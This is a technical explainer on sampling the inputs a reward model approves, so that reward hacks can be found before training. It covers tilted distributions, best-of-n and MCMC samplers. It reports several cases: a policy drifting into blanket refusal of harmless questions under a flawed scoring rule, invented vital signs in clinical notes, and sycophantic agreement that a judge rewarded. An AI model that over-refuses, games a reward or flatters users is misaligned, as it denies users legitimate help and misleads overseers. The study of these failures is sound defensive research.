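# Sampling the inputs a reward model or classifier would approve, as a way to find reward hacks before training

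## Why look at everything a reward model would approve?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores responses as a stand-in for human judgment. AI developers use it to train another model, called the policy. The policy produces answers or actions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more common. If the reward model scores some kind of bad answer too highly, training can make that kind of answer more common too. One way to look for such mistakes before training is to generate many inputs that the reward model scores highly and check which ones deserve their scores.

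### How a score becomes a training target

Reward models for chatbots mostly learn from comparisons. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and train it on the pairs. The usual loss function comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write A for the answer the annotator picked, B for the other answer, and r for the score:

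loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A scores two points higher than B, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, but if B scores two points higher, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

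The training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. And because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the loss does not determine how scores for different prompts compare. A score of 3 therefore does not by itself mean "good enough", so anyone describing which answers a reward model "approves" has to choose a threshold.

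Developers then train the policy to increase the score. The standard objective is the average score minus a KL penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from a reference distribution, normally that of the policy before this stage of training. Developers include the penalty because they expect the score to be unreliable far from familiar text.

Other scorers can fill the same role. An outcome reward model is a classifier that learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect and outputs a probability of correctness. For mathematics and code, developers often use an answer checker or a suite of unit tests instead of a learned model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks all as evaluators that compress what people want into a number. Lambert reports that many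 developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty, partly because checkable rewards are less prone to exploitation. These rewards can still be exploited, however. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists test-suite exploitation as a form of reward hacking, and cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, its variant trained by reinforcement learning, in 13.9%.

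### What reward hacking looks like

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. For example, in one run from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, which takes both images and text, to answer questions about charts using a reward that depended only on the answer's format. Reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Accuracy gained per unit of reward was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that also depended on the answer itself.

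That result is not very surprising, since the reward was for format. The other half of the study is more instructive, because its reward looks fairly reasonable at first sight. The task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. On a risky item, the model got 3 points for refusing and lost 3 for answering. On a harmless item, it got 1.5 for answering and lost 1.5 for refusing. On an ambiguous item, it got 2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering. If we ignore some small terms for length and repetition, a policy that cannot tell harmless items from risky ones does better by refusing when the chance of risk exceeds one third. In the training set without ambiguous items, 234 of 649 items were risky, or 36%, so refusing everything without looking at the image scores slightly better than answering everything.

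As expected, the 2-billion-parameter model drifted towards refusal. A much larger model, acting as judge, classified 42.6% of its outputs as reward hacking and rated its average quality 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale than before reinforcement learning. At 32 billion parameters, the hacking rate was only 18.3%, but 54.9% of the answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues relied on an AI judge and tested a single model family, so the exact rates warrant some caution. The incentive to refuse follows from the scoring rule and doesn't depend on the judge.

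*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which more measured reward means strictly less true reward. The refusal run fits that definition, but the chart run, judged by accuracy, does not, because its accuracy rose slightly. The chart run is reward hacking only in the wider sense.

A careful reader could have caught both flaws in advance, because people wrote these rewards in a few lines. Nobody can check a learned reward model by reading it. These models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and the only practical way to find out what one rewards is to give it inputs and look at the scores. This requires choosing which inputs to test.

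### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward does. Accuracy therefore depends on which pairs are used, and the usual choice is a held-out set of human comparisons. During training, however, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers. If these differ a lot from the answers in the held-out set, the measured accuracy can be misleading.

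Suppose an odd style of answer makes up one in ten thousand test answers. If the reward model scores that style absurdly high, its accuracy barely changes, but training will push the policy towards the style. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimization concentrates on the regions where its error is large and positive, including outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data.

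Measurements during training often show this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard experiment, in which a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human judges and a second model, trained to imitate it, supplies the reward. The gold score rises at first and then falls as the policy moves further from its starting point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from rubrics, which are checklists of grading criteria, instead of a learned reward model. In its medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training-style score kept climbing to 72%.

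A reward model's accuracy predicts how well a policy trained on it will turn out, but not reliably enough. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the ground truth and compared the accuracy of the others with how well policies trained on them turned out. The rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports similar limits for its own score. The score gives a rough signal among weak reward models, but results after training level off for reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 points, and they drop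 sharply when the policy and the reward model descend from different base models. *CriticHack* (2026), which concerns visual reward models for robots, also treats ranking accuracy as an imperfect guide to what happens after optimization.

Wen and colleagues found that testing the reward model on answers from the policy about to be trained did not reliably help. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more than their origin. For PPO, accuracy predicted best when the preferred answer in each pair came from near the top of the gold ranking. This lends some support to examining answers the reward model itself scores highly, though the evidence is indirect because the ranking used the gold score. A strongly optimized policy ends up producing high-scoring answers, so mistakes on those answers do the most harm.

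Drift does not always end in hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that was calibrated once, on answers from four other models, and then frozen while a small Qwen model trained against it. Over 25,600 of the policy's own answers per run, the gap between the stated probability of correctness and the actual rate averaged 0.074, about half that of a comparison judge, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The researchers established this after the fact, using an answer key. A developer with an untested reward model would like to know in advance whether drift will lead to hacking.

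### Accepted sets and level sets

The alternative to a fixed test set is to start from a score and look for the inputs that receive it. For example, suppose a website's password meter gives one point each for having at least ten characters, a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, and the site accepts any password that scores three points or more.

The accepted set is all inputs that score at least a chosen threshold, which here is three points. It includes "vK7#qmWz2x" and "Password1!", which both score four, and "Summer2026", which scores three. A level set is all inputs with the same score, so "vK7#qmWz2x" and "Password1!" are in the same level set. When scores vary continuously, a level set in practice is all inputs whose scores fall within a narrow band. A wrongly accepted input is one in the accepted set that a careful human judge would reject, such as "Password1!" or "Summer2026", which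 any security engineer would reject. The meter also wrongly rejects some inputs. For example, a long string of unrelated lowercase words is a decent password but scores one point. Searching the accepted set can't find these mistakes because they lie outside it.

Comparing the two four-point passwords shows that the meter is flawed, because its score does not depend on how easily someone could guess the string. Level sets are useful because they allow this kind of comparison. When two inputs have the same score but one is better, either the score does not depend on whatever makes it better, or it does and something else cancels out the difference. For example, a reward model might subtract a point for a factual error and add one for extra length. One pair is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a few hundred inputs from the same level set often are. If a property varies freely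 among them and nothing else shifts to compensate, the score does not depend on that property.

When a Bradley-Terry reward model gives two answers to the same prompt equal scores, it predicts that people choosing between them would split evenly. If people nearly always pick the same answer, that prediction is wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a flawed evaluator that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

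In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in real reward models for mathematics. When they deleted the problem statement and left only the solution, the scores barely moved. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions without the questions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.1%, against 66.5% with the questions and 64.4% with no selection. But the scores moved a good deal when the researchers changed the numbers in the question instead of deleting it. This suggests that the score responds to a clash between question and solution but hardly at all to the question's absence, perhaps because a written solution tends to give away what the problem was.

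Vision scientists have worked with the same idea for longer. They call stimuli metamers if they differ physically but a given system processes them as equivalent, and *MAME* describes searching for metamers as a way to learn what a system is sensitive to. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes a 2023 experiment with over a dozen image classifiers, in which researchers constructed images that matched a natural image in a network's deep layers. Many of these images looked like noise to human viewers.

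### Four methods and four tests

Nobody can list the accepted set of a real reward model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. Any method therefore has to select inputs. Sampling draws many inputs at random from the accepted set or a level set, in proportions that depend on a chosen reference distribution, so that people can check what share deserve their score. Adversarial optimization searches directly for inputs that get a high score they do not deserve. Feature visualization constructs an input that strongly activates a chosen unit or output of a network, to see what that part responds to. Model inversion reconstructs inputs from a model's outputs, usually to recover what its training data looked like.

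Four tests separate these methods, and the password meter illustrates each of them.

- Finding: does the method produce bad inputs with high scores? A single "Password1!" is enough to pass.
- Covering: does it reach the different kinds of bad input? A thousand variations on "Password1!" would not bring to light that the meter also accepts a user's own name and birthday.
- Counting: can it say how common bad inputs are? Among random strings that pass the meter, guessable ones are extremely rare, and among passwords that people actually choose they are not, so a count means little without its reference distribution.
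- Predicting: does it identify the bad inputs that a trained policy will go on to exploit? For the meter, these are the strings that hurried users type once the site turns down their first attempt. For a policy, the answer depends on more than the reward model and the starting point, since *SimHack* (2026) shows the same initial policy beginning to hack at very different times under different training recipes.

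## Which inputs should be sampled?

An accepted set specifies which inputs can be sampled, but not how often to draw each one. Suppose a reward model approves a thousand sensible answers to a prompt and a billion strings of gibberish. If the sampler draws every approved string equally often, about one draw in a million is sensible. If it draws approved strings in proportion to how often a working chatbot would write them, someone could read samples all day without seeing any gibberish. The share of approved inputs that deserve approval therefore depends on the choice of reference distribution, which sets how likely each input is before it is scored.

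### Uniform, realistic, or the policy's own outputs

The simplest reference distribution gives every possible input the same probability. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses it for classifiers that tell handwritten zeros from ones. The paper estimates how many of all possible grayscale images of a fixed size receive each score, which is called the output distribution. Weighting all inputs equally requires no assumptions about which ones matter, so it can expose behavior that nobody thought to look for. However, nearly every input is noise. Even at the scores that real digits receive, unrecognizable images heavily outnumber recognizable ones.

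A uniform reference is also not fully neutral. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, strings of exactly 100 tokens make up 99.998% of all strings of up to 100 tokens, so a uniform draw is almost always as long as the limit allows. If the reward model favors length, the sample will overstate how highly it scores answers of ordinary length. Drawing characters uniformly instead of tokens would give a different distribution.

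The choice of reference can change what a study finds about the same reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how quickly extreme scores become rare. They used the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 strings written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Scores for the chatbot's text roughly followed a normal curve. Scores for the random tokens had a heavier upper tail than a normal curve, but statistical tests were ambiguous about how heavy. The random strings were also much longer, so this isn't a clean comparison. The researchers gave more weight to the chatbot's text because they considered a chatbot a more reasonable starting policy than a random-token generator.

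A realistic reference draws its inputs from a model of real data. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used a renderer for scenes of simple objects and neural image generators for digits and clothing. Images that fool the classifier but look like static get almost no weight, so the mistakes in the sample are on inputs that could plausibly occur. The generator determines which mistakes can appear. When the researchers stopped the renderer from drawing cubes, any scene that the classifier confidently labelled as containing a cube had to be an error. The sample also cannot include inputs that the generator is unable to produce, however highly the classifier scores them.

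For a reward model, the inputs that matter most are the ones the policy will produce, so the untrained policy's outputs are a natural reference. They include mistakes that people seldom make. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026), the language model Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a larger model scored the notes for completeness. About 1.6% of the notes contained three or more invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that wasn't in the transcript. The scoring model overrated these notes because its rubric rewarded documented vital signs. A collection of doctors' notes would presumably contain few like them.

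The weakness of this reference is that outputs the policy rarely produces are also rare in the sample. The researchers had eight labeled notes, and if 1.6% of notes contain such a fabrication, eight random notes will include none 88% of the time. The policy's current outputs are good evidence of how it behaves now but not of what training will make common.

A sampler can move gradually between the policy and the uniform distribution. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the policy's probabilities to a power α and rescale them to add up to one. Setting α = 1 gives the policy, and α = 0 gives the uniform distribution. Values in between make rare outputs more common while still favoring language over noise.

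### Formulas for the three kinds of sample

The reference probability of an input x is p(x), its score is r(x), and Z is the constant that makes each formula's probabilities add up to one, so its value differs between formulas. For a chatbot, x is an answer to one fixed prompt.

- Level set at score s: p(x) / Z if r(x) is within ε of s, otherwise 0
- Accepted set at threshold t: p(x) / Z if r(x) ≥ t, otherwise 0
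- Tilted distribution at penalty weight β: p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

A level-set sample is used to find what the score ignores, such as how easy a password is to guess. The band has width ε because a random input almost never scores exactly s. Booth and colleagues instead use a soft band, where an input's weight decreases smoothly with its distance from the target score. As the band narrows, the sample approaches the exact level set.

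An accepted-set sample can be used to estimate what share of the inputs scoring above the threshold deserve approval, when inputs come from the reference distribution. Z is also useful here, because it is the probability that a random input from that distribution is accepted. The same formula describes an ideal policy under a hard rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Every string with a curse word gets probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities.

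The tilted distribution is for predicting what training will produce. It has no score cutoff, so every input stays possible, but each extra point of score multiplies an input's probability by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5.

A tilted sample is a mixture of level-set samples, weighted towards high scores. Inputs with the same score all get the same multiplier, so tilting changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of inputs at that score. If 30% of the answers that score 5 are bad under the reference distribution, 30% of them are still bad after tilting, at any β.

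The tilted distribution also avoids the problem that a single threshold can be strict for one prompt and lax for another. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes the accepted set but not the tilted distribution, because it multiplies Z and every unnormalized probability by the same factor.

### Why training aims at the tilted distribution

The KL penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference distribution. For a policy with output distribution q, that divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(q(x)/p(x)). With the penalty subtracted from the average score, the training objective is:

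J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

Call the tilted distribution π, so that π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

r(x) = β log(π(x)/p(x)) + β log Z

Now put this expression for r(x) into the objective. The terms with p(x) cancel, leaving:

J(q) = β log Z − β Σ q(x) log(q(x)/π(x))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the last sum is the KL divergence of the policy from the tilted distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the unique best policy.

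Dymetman (2026) stresses in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the proof needs only two facts, that KL divergence is never negative and that Z is finite. Z is finite if there are finitely many possible outputs or if the score has an upper limit.

Korbak and colleagues reach the same result through Bayesian inference. The reference distribution serves as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, or several if there is a tie. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino trace the mathematics to information theory papers from 1966 and 1975, and Dymetman describes how researchers in control theory, and then in language modeling, rediscovered it largely independently.

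The ideal end point of training depends only on the reference policy, the score and β. All three are available before training starts, so in principle one can sample from it without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* approximates it by drawing 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from an untrained policy and weighting each answer by exp(r(x)/β).

A real model may fall short of this ideal, because the network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution or training may stop well before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that developers often get much the same effect by stopping early as by adding an explicit penalty, but expresses doubt that the formal result applies to early stopping.

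### A worked example

Suppose an untrained policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Good answers have probability 0.899 and a reward model score of 2. Bland ones have probability 0.1 and score 1. An exploit, which is a worthless answer that the reward model badly overrates, has probability 0.001 and score 8.

At β = 1, the weights are 0.899 × e² = 6.64 for good answers, 0.1 × e = 0.27 for bland ones and 0.001 × e⁸ = 2.98 for the exploit. They add up to 9.90, so the exploit's share is 2.98/9.90, or 30%. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

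| Kind of answer | Score | Untrained policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 89.9% | 91.8% | 67.1% | 0.5% |
| Bland | 1 | 10.0% | 6.2% | 2.7% | under 0.1% |
| Exploit | 8 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 30.1% | 99.4% |
| Average score | | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 8.0 |

At β = 2, bland answers become less common, and good answers and the exploit each gain about two percentage points. The exploit still accounts for only about one answer in fifty. At β = 0.5, almost all of the policy's answers are the exploit. Someone watching only the average score would see steady improvement throughout.

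Ordinary sampling from the untrained policy would give little warning, because a thousand draws miss the exploit 37% of the time. Sampling only accepted answers hardly helps if the threshold is 1.5, since only one accepted answer in 900 is the exploit. With a threshold of 5, every accepted answer is the exploit, but a developer who doesn't know about it has no particular reason to pick 5.

The exploit takes over if its score advantage is large enough to offset its rarity. It scores 6 points higher than good answers, so tilting multiplies its odds against them by exp(6/β). Those odds start at 1 to 899 and become even when 6/β equals log 899, at β ≈ 0.88. As a rule of thumb, a kind of output overtakes good answers once its score advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it was at the start. Because the multiplier grows exponentially as β falls, a small decrease in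 β can turn a rare exploit into the most common output, so it makes sense to sample at several values of β and not only the planned one.

Reweighting a pool of ordinary answers can also miss rare exploits. If the exploit's probability were 1 in 100,000, a pool of 8,192 answers would contain no example of it 92% of the time. Yet at β = 0.5, the exploit would still make up 64% of the tilted distribution. Finding exploits that rare requires sampling algorithms that move towards high scores.

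### What a tilted sample can miss

Suppose there is a second exploit, also with probability 0.001, that scores 6. At β = 0.5 it makes up only about 2% of the tilted distribution, because the first exploit takes up most of the probability. If the developer finds the first exploit and corrects its score to 0, the second's share rises to 77%. A tilted sample is therefore good at showing the worst mistake, but much less good at showing others until that one is fixed.

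Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs people should label to correct a reward model before training. They assume that the unknown true reward lies within some distance of the current one. Each reward within that distance has its own tilted distribution. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these distributions gives it, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. The resulting "envelope distribution" is a flatter version of the current reward model's tilted distribution, with more probability on the outputs just below the top. They found the flattening necessary when a reward model overrates several bad outputs to different degrees.

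One of their experiments is close to the worked example. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user stated a wrong belief, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could calculate the tilted distribution exactly. Their β is the inverse of the penalty weight, and their main setting corresponds to β = 0.25 in this report's notation. Tilting raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

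They then labeled sampled answers and corrected the judge on those answers only. With 256 labels on the untrained model's own outputs, the error after tilting was still above 33%, because 97% of the labels had gone to correct answers. With 256 labels on envelope samples instead, the error was 2.1%. Labeling every possible answer at least once took 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the untrained model.

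The result was similar with real training on clinical notes. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8% when the eight labeled notes came from the untrained policy, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope distribution. The labeling budget was the same, so the difference came from which outputs were labeled. However, another language model stood in for physicians as the final judge, and the assumption that the true reward is near the current one usually can't be verified.

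### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

One position is that it doesn't matter if a reward model gives high scores to noise, because no policy would ever produce it. The opposing position is that a policy trained for long enough will stop producing realistic text, so the reward model's behavior on unrealistic text eventually matters.

The tilted distribution gives some support to the first position. Kwa and colleagues used an optimizer to build strings of 133 tokens that Starling scores highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chatbot and scored less than three points above the chatbot's average. By the rule of thumb above, β would have to fall to about 0.002 before that string could compete with ordinary answers. They calculated that a policy that used the string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (natural-log units) from the chatbot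 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This calculation covers only one string, though. If a vast number of similar strings score equally well, their total probability is what matters, and the study did not measure it.

Results from trained models also suggest this. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) constructs meaningless text that reward models score highly, but notes that reward hacking in earlier studies mostly stays within meaningful language. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning gave answers that they were already quite likely to write before that training.

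*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared six trained models with the same models before training, mostly using thousands of attempts per question. Of the questions each trained model solved, at most 2% were ones the untrained version did not solve. On one set of graph-coloring problems, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem.

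These studies of reasoning are limited as evidence about reward hacking, because they measure correct solutions to checkable problems and exploits may behave differently. A starting model that can already solve nearly every question, given enough attempts, has few solutions left to discover, but a kind of gibberish that the reward model overrates could be entirely new to it.

Those who take the opposing position note that the penalty may be weak, absent or measured from a moving point. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. Others periodically reset the reference distribution to the current policy, and *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that the tilt then accumulates. Multiplying by exp(r(x)/β) twice is the same as multiplying once by exp(2r(x)/β), so two full rounds at β = 2 end where one round at β = 1 would. In the worked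 example, four rounds at the apparently safe setting of β = 2 take the exploit from 0.1% to 99%.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce behavior the starting policy rarely shows. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model failed all eight of its initial attempts on 3,795 problems, then solved about 65% of them at least once during training. But a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so this model may have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally before training.

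Language drift is stronger evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty that kept it to one language made the text more readable but reduced performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) treats this trade-off as an instance of a theorem that developers cannot constrain language drift without reducing expected reward.

A developer can partly check the conditions on which each position depends. Noise is irrelevant only if its score lead is small compared with β times the logarithm of its rarity, counting all similar strings together, and the penalty applies throughout the run. The scores must also not have a heavy tail, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting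 point, so the penalty gives no protection. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. The main exception was random tokens, where the results were ambiguous.

A policy learns only from outputs it produces. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that training remains practical when the starting model gives correct responses a probability that is not vanishingly small. So a policy can reach gibberish only through a series of intermediate outputs, each scoring higher than the last and each something the current policy sometimes writes. This kind of training, at least, will probably not find an isolated high-scoring string.

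The two sides also tend to use "unrealistic" differently, to mean either rare in ordinary text or like a string of random tokens. Reasoning that switches between English and Chinese is rare in ordinary text, so a sampler with a realistic reference would seldom produce it. A sampler with a uniform reference would almost never produce it either, because it is nothing like a string of random tokens. A tilted sample can include such text if β is small enough and the untrained policy switches languages even occasionally.

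## How are the samples drawn?

The formulas for accepted sets, level sets and tilted distributions give each input's probability only up to the constant Z, which is a sum over every possible input. Nobody can compute that sum for a real reward model, so a sampler has to draw inputs in the right proportions without knowing Z. The simplest samplers need only a generator and the scores, but they waste most of their computation. More elaborate samplers waste less, but they can miss whole kinds of input while appearing to work.

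### Keeping what passes

Rejection sampling draws inputs from the reference distribution, scores them and keeps those that reach the threshold. The kept inputs are independent draws from the accepted set, with the same relative probabilities as under the reference distribution, and the share kept is an estimate of Z.

The number of draws needed depends on the pass rate. If one draw in 1,000 passes, keeping 200 inputs takes about 200,000 draws. Real pass rates can be much lower. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used a small model trained on children's stories to sample stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. For this task, rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

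Rejection sampling also works for the tilted distribution if the highest possible score, r_max, is known. The sampler keeps each draw with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β). In the earlier worked example, with an exploit that scores 8, it keeps about one draw in 300 at β = 1. But someone looking for unknown exploits doesn't know the highest score. If they set r_max to 2 because no answer so far has scored higher, the formula gives the exploit a "probability" of about 400, and the samples come out in the wrong proportions.

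Best-of-n sampling instead keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if no two different answers have the same score, best-of-n returns an answer x with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than x and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

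A widely used formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference distribution:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence, let u be the share of reference answers that score below the chosen answer. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats.

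The derivation assumes that each individual answer is very unlikely, so that u varies smoothly. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. If there are two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 that is about two million times δ, so the formula is very accurate for long free-form answers but can be badly wrong for one-word verdicts.

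Keeping only the top thousandth of answers takes about as much compute per sample as best-of-1,000, but its divergence from the reference is exactly log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 stays closer to the reference because 37% of batches contain no answer from the top thousandth, and it then returns a lower-scoring one.

Best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution poorly because it uses only the ranking of scores. In the worked example, best-of-1,000 returns the exploit 63% of the time. If the exploit scored 3 instead of 8, it would still rank first, so best-of-1,000 would return it just as often. In the tilted distribution at β = 1, its share would fall from 30% to 0.3%. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino note that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution in the limit under simplifying assumptions, but doesn't generally match it at finite n.

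*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) fixes this by drawing n answers and picking one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β). For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the chosen answer's distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 0.5, 140 draws are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the same guarantee takes about 550,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares soft best-of-n with another variant, which draws a random number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This variant comes close to tilting when scores are uniformly distributed.

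These methods can only return answers that the generator produced, so like reweighting a pool of ordinary answers, they usually miss very rare exploits.

### Changing one token at a time

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from some input and makes many small random changes, accepting or refusing each one so that over a long run it visits inputs in the right proportions. Let π be the target distribution and q(x′|x) the probability of proposing a change from x to x′. The usual rule accepts the change with probability:

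min(1, [π(x′)/π(x)] · [q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)])

Z appears in both π(x′) and π(x), so it cancels. Suppose β = 0.5 and a word swap raises the score by one point but lowers the text's log-probability by 3 nats. The higher score adds 2 to the log of the target and the lower probability subtracts 3, for a net change of −1. If the swap and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the sampler accepts the swap with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%.

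Random token swaps are impractical for text, because a 100-token answer with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about five million single-token variants, and nearly all of them are nonsense. A better method proposes each variant with probability proportional to exp(Δ/2), where Δ is the change in the log of the target. The factor of 1/2 balances the proposal against its reverse, so almost everything in the acceptance rule cancels and the sampler accepts most proposals. But calculating every Δ takes five million evaluations of the target per step.

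Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, estimate all of them at once. A neural network represents a token as a vector with a single 1 in it, and can take a gradient with respect to that vector even though only whole tokens are legal inputs. For each position, the gradient entry for a candidate token minus the entry for the current token is an estimate of Δ. Their sampler, called Gibbs-with-Gradients, works as follows:

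1. Compute the gradient at the current input and estimate Δ for every possible single change.
2. Draw one change with probability proportional to exp(Δ/2).
3. Compute the gradient at the new input to get the probability of proposing the reverse change.
4. Accept or refuse the change by the rule above, using the true scores.

Because the last step uses true scores, bad gradient estimates slow the sampler but don't bias it. Grathwohl and colleagues bound the slowdown. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for token swaps the guaranteed efficiency per step is exp(−L) times that of the exact proposal. For a simple model of a magnet on a grid, the guarantee is 67% at any grid size. For a deep network whose gradient changes abruptly from one token to the next, the guarantee may be nearly worthless, since L = 10 gives 0.005%.

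This sampler needs gradients from both the reward model and the reference model, which must share a vocabulary so that their gradients can be added. An open-weight model and a reward model built on it usually meet these requirements, but a reward model behind an API does not.

MCMC mainly fails by getting stuck. Basic Gibbs-with-Gradients changes one position per step, and *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) notes that samplers of this type need a lot of computation when more than about five positions must change together. To turn one fluent sentence into a differently worded one, the chain has to pass through broken sentences. If the least likely of these is 15 nats below the starting sentence in log-probability, the sampler accepts the step down to it about three times in ten million, so the chain may spend its whole run on variations of one answer.

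One shortcut, which several groups have used, is to sample text with gradient methods built for continuous spaces. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that all the earlier gradient-based text samplers it examined fail to sample from their intended distribution. Its corrected samplers also produced more fluent text. Sampling in the right proportions hardly matters for finding one fluent example, but it is essential for estimating how common a flaw is.

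### Visiting every score equally often

The physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published a different kind of sampler in 2001, to count how many states of a physical system have each energy. Applied to a reward model or classifier, it estimates the output distribution while collecting examples from every level set.

A sampler would spend equal time at every score, however rare, if it visited each input with probability inversely proportional to the number of inputs that share its score. These counts are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them as it runs. It divides the range of scores into bins and keeps two histograms, both starting at zero. S holds the running estimate of the logarithm of the number of inputs in each bin, and H counts recent visits to each bin.

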